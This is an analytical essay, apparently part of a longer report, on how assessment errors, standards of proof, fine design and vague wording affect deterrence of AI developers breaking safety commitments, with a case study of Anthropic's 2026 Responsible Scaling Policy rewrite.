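The assessor from the earlier examples catches 80% of violators and wrongly flags 10% of compliant developers. When 10% of developers violate their commitments, it makes 9 wrongful findings for every 8 correct ones, so about 53% of its findings are wrongful.

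The proportion of findings that are wrongful depends heavily on how many developers violate. If only 2 in 100 do, about 86% of findings are wrongful, and if none do, all of them are. The assessor's two rates stay the same, and so does the difference in risk that makes developers comply. The proportion rises because successful deterrence leaves fewer violators to catch and more compliant developers to accuse by mistake.

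This could cause trouble for a scheme that works, although applying it to AI companies is an inference. If a dozen frontier developers each made ten checkable promises and broke 2% of them, the assessor would correctly report about two broken promises and wrongly report about twelve. Journalists who looked into the reports would find most of them mistaken and might conclude that the assessor was incompetent, even though its presence could be the reason so few promises were broken.

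Courts could face a related difficulty, because American civil cases usually require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the accusation is more likely true than not. When 10% of developers violate, there is only a 47% chance that a developer reported by this assessor has done so. An enforcer that had no other evidence and applied the standard literally would drop every case. Developers would then have no reason to comply until the violation rate passed about 11%, when the same report would meet the standard.

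In *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, Kaplow objects to the preponderance standard because whether somebody is more likely guilty than not depends on how common guilt is, while the threshold that deters most does not. He contrasts his result with the impression some earlier work gives, including Demougin and Fluet's.

In *Deterrence versus judicial error*, Demougin and Fluet (2005) compare the standards of proof in common-law and civil-law countries. They argue that the common-law standard may well give people the greatest possible incentive to behave properly but, contrary to what legal scholars usually claim, does not minimise the expected number of errors. The higher and vaguer civil-law standard can be understood as a compromise between providing this incentive and avoiding errors for its own sake.

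Much of the disagreement comes down to where the court starts. If it begins by treating guilt and innocence as equally likely, whatever the true rate of violations, then "more likely than not" is the halfway threshold and deters best. If it starts from the true rate, the standard tightens as violations become rarer:

- With 10% of developers violating, the court would need a score above about 2.1, which catches 46% of violators and requires a penalty above 2.26*g*.
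- With 1% violating, it would need a score above about 3.3, which catches only about 10% of violators and requires a penalty of more than ten times *g*.

By inference, a body that enforces AI commitments would do better to decide in advance what evidence is enough for a penalty than to judge the overall probability of guilt in each case. Otherwise, as deterrence made violations rarer, the same evidence would leave guilt less likely, and the body would gradually find it harder to justify penalties.

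### Useful conduct that penalties discourage

The halfway threshold is best only if wrongful penalties do no harm beyond making compliance less attractive. Kaplow (2011), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, adds that these penalties may also discourage desirable conduct, which he calls chilling. For example, a shop may avoid a promotional price for fear of a competition lawsuit, and a doctor may turn away high-risk patients for fear of a mistaken malpractice verdict.

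In his model, some people can commit a harmful act or do nothing, and others can do something useful or do nothing. The enforcer sometimes mistakes the useful act for the harmful one. Let *D* be what society gains when the risk of penalty for harmful acts rises by one percentage point, and *C* what it loses when the risk for useful acts rises by one point. A looser threshold raises both risks, and the enforcer should keep loosening it until

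*D* × (rise in correct penalties) = *C* × (rise in wrongful penalties).

*D* is large if the harm is great and many people are close to being deterred. *C* is large if opportunities for useful conduct are common, the conduct is valuable, and many people are close to giving it up.

In the suspicion score example, the halfway threshold is right only if *C* and *D* are equal. If *C* is four times *D*, the enforcer should require a higher score before penalising, which would catch about 62% of harmful acts and penalise 4.5% of useful ones. If *D* is four times *C*, it should require a lower score, which would catch about 95% of harmful acts and penalise 38% of useful ones.

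The size of the harm doesn't matter when wrongful penalties only make compliance less attractive, because both errors then affect the same people making the same choice. The harm that each deterred violation avoids counts equally on both sides and cancels out. It no longer cancels once wrongful penalties affect different people or different choices, so its size then matters. Kaplow thinks this second situation is the usual one and calls the older lesson about maximising deterrence "a quite misleading basis for system design".

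AI developers seem to fit both descriptions, although this is an inference. As in the older models, wrongful penalties make keeping a promise less worthwhile. They may also discourage developers from releasing a useful AI model or making promises at all. Kaplow's model excludes people who choose among a harmful act, a useful act and doing nothing, but he says that including them would complicate the analysis without changing its character. If a broken commitment could contribute to a catastrophe, *D* is very large, so the case for a loose threshold is strong. But this applies only to commitments whose breach is that dangerous, and many promises in safety frameworks concern paperwork and timing.

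An enforcer can also raise the risk for violators by investigating more cases instead of loosening the threshold. Kaplow notes that more investigations cost money but cause less chilling. He also finds, consistent with the comparison of thresholds above, that chilling is another reason for high penalties, because they let the enforcer demand stronger proof.

### What better evidence does to the two errors

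Better evidence makes violators easier to distinguish from compliant developers. Suppose that access to internal logs raises the violators' average score from 2 to 3, while the scatter stays the same. At the new halfway threshold, the assessor catches 93.3% of violators and wrongly reports 6.7% of compliant developers, and the penalty need only exceed 1.15*g*. A stricter threshold that reports only 1% of compliant developers would still catch 75% of violators, and the penalty would have to exceed 1.35*g*. That penalty is still lower than the 1.46*g* required by the best threshold on the old evidence, and the average burden on compliant developers falls from 0.23*g* to less than 0.014*g*.

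Rizzolli and Saraceno describe better forensic technology as reducing both missed violations and wrongful penalties at a given evidence threshold. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) assumed that greater accuracy always reduces both errors. Mungan, Obidzinski and Oytana (2023) show that one of the errors can become more common if the authorities also reset the threshold to maximize deterrence with the new evidence.

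In a hypothetical example, an assessor checks whether developers' test logs are complete, which catches 60% of violators and wrongly implicates 5% of compliant developers. It then adds software that searches company messages for signs of skipped tests, which catches another 20% of violators but implicates another 8% of compliant developers. The difference between a violator's risk of being implicated and a compliant developer's rises from 55 to 67 percentage points, so an assessor that wants maximum deterrence should use the software even though it more than doubles wrongful findings.

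Wrongful penalties can also fall while missed violations rise. The two errors cannot both rise, and deterrence improves in every case because the error that falls always falls by more than the other rises. The effect may be slight. In one of Mungan and colleagues' mathematical examples, better evidence raises the best catch rate from about 79% to 82%, while the rate of wrongful penalties rises only from 23.5% to 23.8%.

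They also consider how much evidence voters would require for a conviction as evidence improves. Law-abiding voters worry about crime and about being wrongly punished themselves, but they give no weight to the harm punishment does to offenders, so they would convict on weaker evidence than is best for society as a whole. Better evidence makes them less tolerant of wrongful convictions for serious crimes, at least if both types of error would otherwise fall, but it can make them more tolerant for minor crimes. In an example with fairly small harms, the rate of wrongful convictions that voters prefer rises from 1.3% to 3.8% as accuracy improves. Crime falls, but society is worse off overall because it punishes too much.

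### Two assessors instead of one

An enforcer can also ask a second assessor for an opinion. Suppose each assessor reports 80% of violators and 10% of compliant developers, and their errors are independent.

| The enforcer penalises if | *pV* | *pC* | Difference | Penalty must exceed about | Average cost to a compliant developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only assessor reports a shortfall | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.43*g* | 0.14*g* |
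| Both of two assessors do | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 1.59*g* | 0.016*g* |
| Either of two assessors does | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 1.30*g* | 0.25*g* |
| At least two of three do | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 1.15*g* | 0.03*g* |

Requiring both assessors to agree works like a stricter threshold, and accepting either report works like a looser one. If 10% of developers violate, about 12% of findings are wrongful when both must agree, compared with 64% when either report is enough. Accepting either report deters more in this example because each assessor misses more violators (20%) than it wrongly accuses compliant developers (10%). If each assessor caught 90% of violators and wrongly accused 20% of compliant developers, requiring agreement would deter more. The majority rule reduces both errors relative to a single assessor, but requires a third assessor.

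Combining assessors' scores works better than combining their verdicts, because a pass or fail doesn't show how close the case was. In the earlier example, where suspicion scores average 0 and 2, if two assessors each use the halfway threshold, the difference in risk stays at 0.683, the same as with one assessor. This is true whether the enforcer requires both reports or accepts either. If the assessors instead average their scores before deciding, much of the noise cancels out. They catch 92% of violators and wrongly report 8% of compliant developers, which lowers the necessary penalty to 1.19*g*.

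All this depends on the errors being independent, and in practice they often won't be. If two assessors both rely on test logs from the developer, a gap in the logs misleads both of them. If both measure honesty with the MASK benchmark, which xAI used for its promise, any fault in the benchmark affects both results. They may also misread an ambiguous clause in a safety framework in the same way.

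Suppose the two assessors rely on the same data in half of all cases, and so always reach the same verdict in those cases. Requiring both to report a violation before imposing a penalty then wrongly penalises 5.5% of compliant developers instead of 1%. Penalising when either reports a violation catches 88% of violators instead of 96%. If the assessors share all their data, the second adds nothing, although two matching reports would probably look more convincing to an enforcer than one.

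This suggests that an AI company's customers or regulators should care less about how many assessors have examined it than about whether those assessors used different tests and obtained their own data. A less skilled second assessor with separate access might be more useful than an excellent one that reads the same documents as the first.

### Retests and appeals

Retesting a developer is equivalent to using a second assessor, so the same arithmetic applies. If the assessor retests only developers that fail, and penalises those that fail twice, the effect is the same as requiring two reports of a violation. If it retests only those that pass, and penalises any that fail either test, the effect is the same as accepting a report from either assessor.

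Deterrence depends partly on who decides when to stop testing. Suppose a developer may repeat a failed test up to twice and counts as compliant if it passes once. If errors are independent, the catch rate falls from 80% to 51%, and the penalty needed for deterrence rises from 1.43*g* to 1.96*g*. Wrongful findings almost disappear, but a strict threshold would achieve that in a more controlled way. Repeated tests can make an assessor more accurate if it insists on seeing every attempt and averages the results, but seeing only the best attempt makes it less accurate.

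Developers usually bring the appeals, since a company that escapes a penalty has no reason to, so appeals remove penalties but never add any. The careful enforcer from the previous section left violators with a 72% risk of a penalty and compliant developers with a 3% risk. If an appeal court overturned 60% of wrongful penalties and 10% of deserved ones, those risks would fall to 64.8% and 1.2%. With a gain of 100 from a violation, the penalty needed to deter it would rise from about 145 to 157, and the average burden on a compliant developer would fall from about 4.3 to 1.9. Appeals would therefore weaken deterrence modestly but greatly reduce undeserved punishment, and the enforcer could restore deterrence with a slightly higher penalty if the law allows one.

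A watchdog or injured customer might also have a right to challenge the enforcer's decision to drop a report. In the same example, the enforcer drops correct reports against 8% of violators and mistaken reports against 7% of compliant developers. If challenges revived half of the correct reports and a tenth of the mistaken ones, the risk of a penalty before any appeal by developers would be 76% for violators and 3.7% for compliant developers, and the necessary penalty would fall to about 138.

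Appeals can also repeat the assessor's errors. A court that hears only the evidence the assessor collected can correct a mistake in reasoning, but it is unlikely to discover that the logs were incomplete.

### Vague promises

So far we have assumed that everyone knows what the commitment requires and that only the facts are in doubt. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) studies the opposite case, in which a company knows what it did but cannot predict where a court will set the standard, because the rule uses words such as "reasonable" or "substantial". Calfee and Craswell returned to this problem in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

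They find that vagueness affects a company's choice in the same way as errors in measuring its conduct, like those in the earlier honesty-test example. Vagueness can lead the company to take too much care or too little, even if courts are as likely to be too lenient as too strict.

Suppose a developer promises "adequate testing" before release. The people who might judge the testing consider ten weeks adequate on average. Each week of testing costs the developer 6, and the penalty for falling short is 100. If everyone agreed on ten weeks, the developer would test for ten weeks.

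If opinions range evenly from eight weeks to twelve, each additional week of testing within that range lowers the risk of a penalty by 25 percentage points. That saves 25 on average and costs 6, so the developer tests for twelve weeks. But if opinions range evenly from no weeks to twenty, each week lowers the risk by only 5 points. That saves 5 on average and still costs 6, so the developer does no testing and pays the penalty.

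Whether a vague standard can make companies take too much care depends on the form of the penalty. Calfee and Craswell compare a rule that makes a company pay for all the harm it causes once it violates the standard with one that makes it pay only for the harm beyond what the law permits. Companies take too much care only under the first rule, because even a slight violation brings a large penalty. Under the second, a slight violation costs almost nothing, and vagueness can only lead to too little care. Multiplying the payment by one over the probability of punishment corrects this exactly. That multiplier would be too large under the first rule, where the right one may even be below one.

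In the testing example, suppose the enforcer charges the developer for each week its testing falls short of what the judge considers adequate. If the charge is 7 a week, the developer tests for about eight and a half weeks when judges' opinions are close together and about three weeks when they are far apart. If the charge is 12, double the weekly saving, the developer tests for ten weeks in both cases. A penalty proportional to the shortfall can therefore work even when the wording is too vague for a fixed fine to work, as long as the rate is high enough and the judges' opinions are spread evenly around the right answer.

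Schwartz's (1998) review of this literature, *Legal Error*, presents Kahan and Grady's objection that a careless party normally pays only for harm that proper care would have prevented. Kahan's example is a cricket ground with a fence that is too low. If a ball flies high enough to clear the required fence too, the owner should not be liable for the injury. On that view, if a court mistakenly requires a higher fence, the owner has no reason to build it when the extra height costs more than the injuries it would prevent.

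Schwartz finds this persuasive when courts can tell which harm the missing care would have prevented. That is often impossible when a car was speeding, and courts may then make the driver pay for all the harm. Although this is an inference, AI incidents are probably more like the speeding cases, since it will rarely be clear whether the skipped tests would have revealed the fault. However, a fine for breaking a commitment when no incident has occurred does not depend on which rule courts use. Schwartz also warns that the analysis is less useful in practice because there is little evidence about how often courts err and how people respond.

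Calfee and Craswell also give an example in which a company pays for the accidents it causes. In that example, too little care is most likely when the right level of care would reduce the risk almost to zero, because the expected cost of accidents is then so small that the company gains little by escaping liability for them. Commitments meant to prevent catastrophes address risks of this kind. This suggests that, if liability for actual harm is the only threat, vague wording is more likely to weaken these commitments than to make developers overcautious.

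Companies often dislike vague rules. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that uncertainty changes a firm's level of care only slightly but can noticeably raise its chance of trouble with the regulator. They think this helps explain why large corporations lobby for clearer rules and will even accept less favourable ones in exchange. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, proposes a different framework, in which less uncertainty tends to make companies both more compliant and better off.

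Frontier developers write their own safety frameworks, so they would not need to lobby to make them clear. Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could have removed the wording that it later called "ambiguous." But the advantage that Baker and Raskolnikov describe comes from avoiding a regulator's disapproval, so a developer that expects little enforcement has little reason to write its promises clearly.

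## How wrongful penalties affect taking part and making promises

A developer that keeps all its promises can still lose money to wrongful penalties. It can avoid them by staying out of the scheme or by promising less, which gives an assessor less to find fault with. Either response weakens the scheme, even if its penalties are large enough to stop every member from breaking its promises.

### The range of workable fines

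Suppose developers can choose whether to join a scheme in which one body assesses them and another fines those that do not comply. Membership might bring customers, government contracts or cheaper insurance, while a developer that stays out gains nothing. Let *S* be what a compliant developer gains by joining, after paying for the safety measures but before any wrongful penalties.

On average, a member that keeps its promises ends up with *S* − *pC* × *F*, and a member that breaks them ends up with *S* + *g* − *pV* × *F*. Keeping them is better than breaking them if the fine is above *g*/(*pV* − *pC*), which is the deterrence condition from earlier. Keeping them is better than staying out if the fine is below *S*/*pC*. A workable fine therefore exists only if

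*g*/(*pV* − *pC*) < *S*/*pC*,

which rearranges to

*pV*/*pC* > 1 + *g*/*S*.

Deterrence alone depends on the difference between a cheater's risk of being penalized and an honest member's. To keep honest members in the scheme as well, the ratio of the cheater's risk to the honest member's must also be large enough. The required ratio is higher when membership is worth little or the gain from cheating is large.

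The first row of the table uses purely illustrative figures, and each later row changes one of them.

| | Fine must exceed | Fine must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case: *pV* = 0.50, *pC* = 0.06, *g* = 0.45, *S* = 0.28 | 1.02 | 4.67 |
| Half as many wrongful penalties: *pC* = 0.03 | 0.96 | 9.33 |
| More violators penalised: *pV* = 0.75 | 0.65 | 4.67 |
| Membership worth half as much: *S* = 0.14 | 1.02 | 2.33 |
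| Cheating pays twice as much: *g* = 0.90 | 2.05 | 4.67 |
| Many more wrongful penalties: *pC* = 0.25 | 1.80 | 1.12 |

In the starting case, violators are about 8.3 times as likely as compliant members to pay a fine. The ratio only has to exceed 2.6, so the range of workable fines is wide. The enforcer should still choose a fine near the bottom of that range, with some margin in case it has misjudged *g* or the error rates. A fine of 1.5 costs a compliant member 0.09 on average, while a fine of 4.5 costs it 0.27, nearly all it gains from membership.

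The two kinds of error no longer matter equally. Cutting the rate of wrongful penalties by three percentage points lowers the minimum fine from 1.02 to 0.96, and so does raising the rate of correct penalties by the same amount. But only the cut in wrongful penalties also raises the maximum fine.

In the last row, no fine gets developers to both join and keep their promises. If the fine is below 1.46, they join and break their promises, because they gain more from membership and cheating together than they expect to lose. If it is above 1.46, nobody joins. The enforcer might solve this by requiring stronger evidence before imposing a penalty, which raises the ratio of correct to wrongful penalties.

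The value of membership may also depend on who else belongs. Suppose the 0.28 consists of a benefit of 0.48 minus 0.20 spent on safety measures, and the benefit is proportional to the share of the industry inside the scheme, currently 60%. If that share fell to 30%, the benefit would be 0.24 and *S* only 0.04. No fine would then work, because it would have to be above 1.02 to deter and below 0.67 to keep honest members. A new scheme has the same problem until enough developers have joined. Treaties often deal with this by taking effect only after a set number of countries have ratified them, and a scheme for AI developers could probably do the same.

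A single fine also has to suit developers of different sizes. A company that would gain 4.5 by breaking a promise is deterred only by a fine above 10.2, but a fine that large would drive out a smaller company with the starting case's figures. If *g* and *S* both grow with a company's size, setting the fine as a percentage of revenue solves this. Such a fine doesn't help when two companies of equal size would gain different amounts from an early release.

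Where the law makes assessment compulsory, a developer that stays out cannot sell in that country, so *S* includes the profit from the whole market. In a large market, the upper limit is then probably far above any fine a court would impose. The limit matters more for voluntary schemes, or for a developer deciding whether to offer one particular model in a small country.

### Frequent checks or severe penalties

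*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) studies a similar problem among people who apply for loans or university places. An institution scores applicants, and those who fall short can improve honestly, fake their way to a higher score or give up. The institution announces in advance how likely it is to detect a fake and what it will do to anyone it catches.

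In the running example, earning a credential costs an applicant 0.6, while inventing assets costs 0.2. An applicant the lender catches faking ends up 2 worse off than one it accepts. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, faking costs 0.3 on average, so the applicant fakes. If it detects 40%, faking costs 1.0 on average, so the applicant earns the credential.

Checks also wrongly flag some honest applicants, and more checks flag more of them. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that, under a condition that makes deterrence worthwhile, the lender's decisions are most accurate when it checks just enough to deter faking. Beyond that point, extra checks only harm honest applicants, who eventually stop applying.

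These two points correspond to the lower and upper limits on the fine. In this part of the model, though, the cheats cannot qualify honestly, and they gain less from acceptance than honest applicants do because they have to pay for the fake. Checks therefore always deter the cheats before driving out honest applicants. An AI developer, however, may be able to either keep or break the same promise, and may gain much more by breaking it, so a workable fine need not exist.

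A simulation of 200,000 applicants, half of them qualified, illustrates the result. Being caught lowers an applicant's payoff by 6 compared with being accepted, and an honest applicant is 22% as likely as a cheat to be flagged. Depending on the applicant, going elsewhere is worth between 0 and 0.9 to those who are qualified, and faking lowers the payoff of those who aren't by between 0.05 and 0.8. With these settings, the lender deters the last cheat when it detects about 16% of fakes. At that point it wrongly flags only 3.5% of honest applicants, but the penalty is so large that about 12% of them have already stopped applying. If it detected half of all fakes, more than 60% of honest applicants would stay away.

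Detection and punishment can replace each other in deterrence because only the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty matters to an applicant, as in Polinsky and Shavell's comparison of fines. But they affect society differently. More detection costs money and flags more honest people, whereas a harsher penalty does more damage to each person wrongly flagged. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that this damage grows faster than the penalty. In their main example, it grows with the square of the penalty, so doubling the penalty and halving detection halves the number of people wrongly flagged but quadruples the harm to each, which doubles the total harm.

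A lender that doesn't bear this harm prefers the harshest penalty allowed and as little detection as possible. In another simulation, the harshest penalty allowed is 8, and the penalty multiplied by the detection rate must reach 0.85 to deter the applicant most tempted to cheat. The lender would then detect about 11% of fakes. With the same settings, the formula for society's best choice, which ignores applicants who withdraw, gives a penalty of about 4.8 and a detection rate of about 18%. The best penalty in that formula doesn't depend on how much people gain by faking, so when they gain more, society should detect more fakes rather than punish harder.

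This evidence comes from equations and simulated applicants. If it carries over to AI, a customer or agency that commissions assessments but loses nothing from false accusations will be tempted to check rarely and punish severely. The range of workable fines is not by itself a reason against this, because a compliant developer loses the same amount on average either way. But a developer that dislikes risk, or that a single large fine could bankrupt, would leave sooner if checks were rare and fines severe.

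### When smaller penalties work better

The minimum fine is proportional to *g*, so the fine for each promise should depend on how much a developer saves by breaking it. Suppose a member makes twenty promises, with the same error rates as in the starting case. Breaking one of them would save 0.45, and breaking any of the other nineteen, which concern paperwork, would save 0.02. A uniform fine of 1.03 deters every violation, but a member that keeps all twenty promises loses 1.24 on average to wrongful penalties, more than four times what it gains by belonging. A fine of 1.03 for the serious promise and 0.046 for each of the others deters violations just as well and reduces the average loss to 0.11. A large uniform fine can therefore drive out honest developers by wrongly penalizing them over trivial matters.

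Fines can also rise with each repeat violation. If errors are independent, the enforcer penalises a violator twice in a row 25% of the time and a compliant developer only 0.36% of the time. Two penalties in a row are therefore much stronger evidence of a violation than one, so the second fine can safely be larger. Rising fines also help an enforcer that doesn't know *g*, because a developer that keeps violating after a small fine shows that it gains more from violating than the enforcer thought.

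If the first finding of a violation brings only a warning, a developer has little reason to keep its promise until it has received one. Penalties that start low therefore suit violations that each do little harm and that the developer would have to repeat to gain much from, such as late reports.

Under a correct-first rule, the enforcer gives a developer time to fix a shortfall before imposing any fine. A wrongly accused developer loses little, since it only has to show that it complied. But if the enforcer catches half of all violators and only makes them do what they promised, violators still avoid the cost half the time, so breaking the promise is profitable. Correct-first rules can deter on their own only if detection is almost certain, as it is when a company has promised to publish a document by a set date. They also work well for honest oversights, which a threat would not have prevented.

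A fine combined with a duty to correct is a stronger deterrent than either alone. If correction removes everything the violator gained, the minimum fine in the starting case falls from 1.02 to 0.51.

In AI development, correcting a violation often does not remove what the developer gained from it. A company that releases a model halfway through its promised tests can run the rest later, but it keeps the customers it won in the meantime. One large fine works better in such cases, especially if the first violation could contribute to a catastrophe and the enforcer cannot safely wait for a second.

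### Promising less

When an assessor compares a developer with the developer's own commitments, every promise has a range of workable fines. Suppose promising a certain test earns a developer 0.15 in customers' trust and running the test costs 0.10. Keeping the promise is then worth 0.05, and breaking it would save 0.10. With the error rates of the starting case, the fine must be between 0.23 and 0.83 for the developer to make the promise and keep it. If the fine is 1.03, the developer's best option is to withdraw the promise.

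Promising less is a less conspicuous way to avoid wrongful penalties than leaving a scheme. The developer remains a member, submits to assessment and passes. Its public score might even improve if it is based on the share of promises kept. Vague wording has a similar effect, because a developer can usually defend what it did under some reading of the promise.

Better detection can also lead to fewer promises. A developer that has been making promises it does not intend to keep may respond by keeping them or by dropping them. If it drops them, it stops misleading its customers, but its models are no safer.

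Timing adds to the temptation. A company may gain trust, staff and political goodwill when it announces a demanding commitment, but face most of the burden years later. If it can revise the commitment freely, it can gain these benefits and withdraw before then.

### Anthropic's rewrite of its safety framework

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from an AI company, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

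Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company will keep its existing safeguards against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. It now treats stronger protection against model theft by well-resourced attackers mainly as a recommendation for the industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

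Anthropic also introduced two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that are "not hard commitments", though the company promises to grade its progress in public. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe how dangerous its models are and why it decided to proceed.

These changes leave an outside assessor with fewer possible shortfalls to find. About once a year, Anthropic will commission a third party to review whether it followed its main procedures, but not what results it achieved. The reviewer could find that a Risk Report came out late, but a missed Roadmap goal is not a violation if Anthropic reports it. Anthropic may also depart from the safeguards described in a Risk Report as long as it tracks and reports noteworthy changes.

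Anthropic still commits to delay in two cases. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all the relevant competitors can make such an argument and it cannot yet match them. Outsiders would struggle to prove that Anthropic had broken either commitment, because both depend on what it knows and believes about other companies.

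Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem, in which companies acting alone cannot achieve what they could together. The total risk depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for.

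Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a more detailed account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), speaking for himself rather than Anthropic. The old policy's higher levels were widely understood to require protection against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much.

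This is why he felt pressure to declare that the models lacked dangerous capabilities. He adds that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have brought the public little visible benefit, and that he felt similar pressure to conclude that safeguards were on course to be strong enough. His admission is credible because it reflects poorly on his employer, but outsiders cannot easily check his view that the company's judgments were reasonable.

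Wrongful penalties played no visible part in this episode. Karnofsky was worried about the burden of keeping the promises, not about an assessor falsely accusing Anthropic of breaking them. The episode is therefore evidence that a developer will revise commitments that have become too burdensome, but not that inaccurate enforcement causes such revisions, which remains an inference from the theory.

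### Whether the old promises were workable

Gallagher sees the policy rewrite as a company changing its rules when they became inconvenient, and notes that current law does not prevent this. On this view, the old policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic, not because its requirements were wrong.

Karnofsky argues that the old promises were a mistake in themselves. The company had worked out what would make the risk low and promised to do that, without asking whether it could. He cites the RAND research institute's judgement that the highest level of protection against theft is not currently possible. He also thinks that staff who find a requirement unreasonable tend to satisfy its wording rather than its purpose, and that such requirements can turn people against safety work in general.

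He contrasts this with a target that was ambitious but achievable. For certain dangerous uses, the old policy required strong defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Several departments with other priorities had to cooperate to build these defences, and Karnofsky believes they would not have done so without a public goal. He expects embarrassment and poor performance reviews to remain a strong incentive under the new policy, although he admits this is an open question.

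Williams and Freund, who are not at Anthropic, began with a rather negative view of the rewrite and became more positive. They note that the pause had always been conditional, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent ones. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the footnote, which would have given it a reason to understate the risk its models added. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they think is the best option.

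Some readers of the old policy did not regard it as conditional. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post, one critic recalls Anthropic employees saying that it was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust* raises the question of how far Anthropic benefited from people who acted on promises it later abandoned. If it did benefit, it did so without ever having to carry out the most expensive promises.

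The promises that Anthropic could have kept with moderate effort help to compare the two readings. A company that only wanted to avoid being caught breaking its promises would have dropped those as well, and Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. But Williams and Freund list other binding promises that it could easily have added, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain level of capability. The case that the old promises were unworkable is therefore fairly strong for the most demanding ones, but it doesn't explain why the company replaced them with so few binding ones.

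The thinner document that Anthropic wrote to satisfy California's law fits the theory better, because it is the one that exposes the company to legal penalties. A company trying to limit its legal exposure would probably write a thinner document, although its contents cannot prove that this was Anthropic's motive.

### Legal minimums and penalties for inaccurate declarations

A law can limit this escape by setting commitments that every developer must make. Gallagher compares this with financial auditing in the United States, where an expert nonprofit writes the accounting standards and a federal regulator oversees it. Mark, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a body modeled on those that stock exchanges and brokers use to regulate themselves under government supervision. Companies would sit on its board alongside independent directors, and it could require measures such as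 having experts try to break a model's safeguards before release.

Legal minimums would address the reason Anthropic gave for its rewrite, because rivals would bear the same burdens. But companies would still be tempted to cheat, because one that secretly skips its tests gains a lead over all the others while they wait for their results. The deterrence condition still has to hold, and accurate assessment matters as much as before.

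Developers also have little reason to promise more than the minimum if they can be fined for falling short of the extra promises. Legislators could penalise only violations of the minimum and leave more ambitious promises to public opinion. Developers would then risk less by making such promises, but customers would have less reason to believe them.

The legal minimum may depend on what companies already do. Karnofsky observes that, in the current political climate, it is much easier to require practices that developers already follow than ones nobody has tried. If companies weaken their voluntary commitments and then do less, a later legal minimum may be lower too. Karnofsky hopes instead that achievable goals will lead companies to adopt more practices that legislators can later require.

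Another remedy penalises companies for describing themselves inaccurately. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) proposes that a company declare how often it will use an AI system for each kind of task. An auditor then tests the system on that mixture of tasks and certifies it if it fails rarely enough. Because the company is tempted to declare mostly easy tasks, an enforcer compares the declaration with the tasks the system later receives and charges a penalty that grows with the square of the error.

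deVadoss simulated 500 companies, each with eight kinds of task. The auditor ran 400 trials on each system and certified those it could show to fail less than 5% of the time. The weight is the size of the penalty relative to the value of a certificate.

| Weight of the penalty | Companies that declare truthfully | Unsafe systems certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 45.7% |
| 1 | 38.0% | 34.2% |
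| 5 | 81.8% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 87.6% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 91.4% | 0.2% |

No finite penalty makes every company perfectly truthful. For a very small lie, the gain is roughly proportional to the size of the lie, while the penalty is proportional to the square of its size, so a company still gains from exaggerating slightly. But the penalty keeps the lies small, and as the table shows, few unsafe systems then obtain a certificate.

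The model leaves out a company's option not to apply for the certificate. The scoring formula charges even honest companies, because it charges for how varied their tasks are as well as for errors in their declarations. At a weight of 10, an honest company in this simulation would pay on average nearly eight times what the certificate is worth, so none would apply voluntarily. The enforcer could solve this by refunding an amount that doesn't depend on the declaration, which would leave the incentive to be truthful unchanged.

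Extending this to safety frameworks is an inference, but penalties for inaccurate declarations would penalize a developer that claimed to have run a full set of tests when it ran half, and not one that truthfully announced it would run very few. Legal minimums address low ambition and these penalties address misdescription, so neither can replace the other.

Penalties for inaccurate declarations would also counter the pressure Karnofsky describes, because developers would be penalized for understating a model's capabilities. But deVadoss assumes that the enforcer eventually learns the truth. It can do that with a record of completed tasks, but it may not be able to with dangerous capabilities. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its models helping with weapons was low. More than nine months later, according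 to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If the company had declared the model safe instead, an enforcer would have had no clear basis for calling the declaration inaccurate.

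## What experiments show about errors and deterrence

The simplest theory holds that wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals weaken deterrence equally, but crime statistics are a poor test of it. Rizzolli and Stanca point out that a rise in convictions may come from more crime, more wrongful convictions or fewer wrongful acquittals, and researchers can rarely tell which. In a laboratory, researchers can set both error rates and observe what people do.

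### Stealing ten euros

Rizzolli and Stanca paired students at the University of Milan-Bicocca and had each decide whether to steal €10 from the other. A check followed, and anyone it found guilty paid a €10 fine but kept any stolen money. The students knew how often the check would make each kind of error. They did not know how much money their partner had, which gave them less reason to steal just to even things out.

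In the first study, 48 students each made ten choices. When the check made no errors, the fine cancelled the gain from stealing, and 29% stole. When half of all thieves escaped the fine, 81% stole. When all thieves and half of the honest students paid the fine, 86.5% stole. With both error rates at 25%, the figure was 77%.

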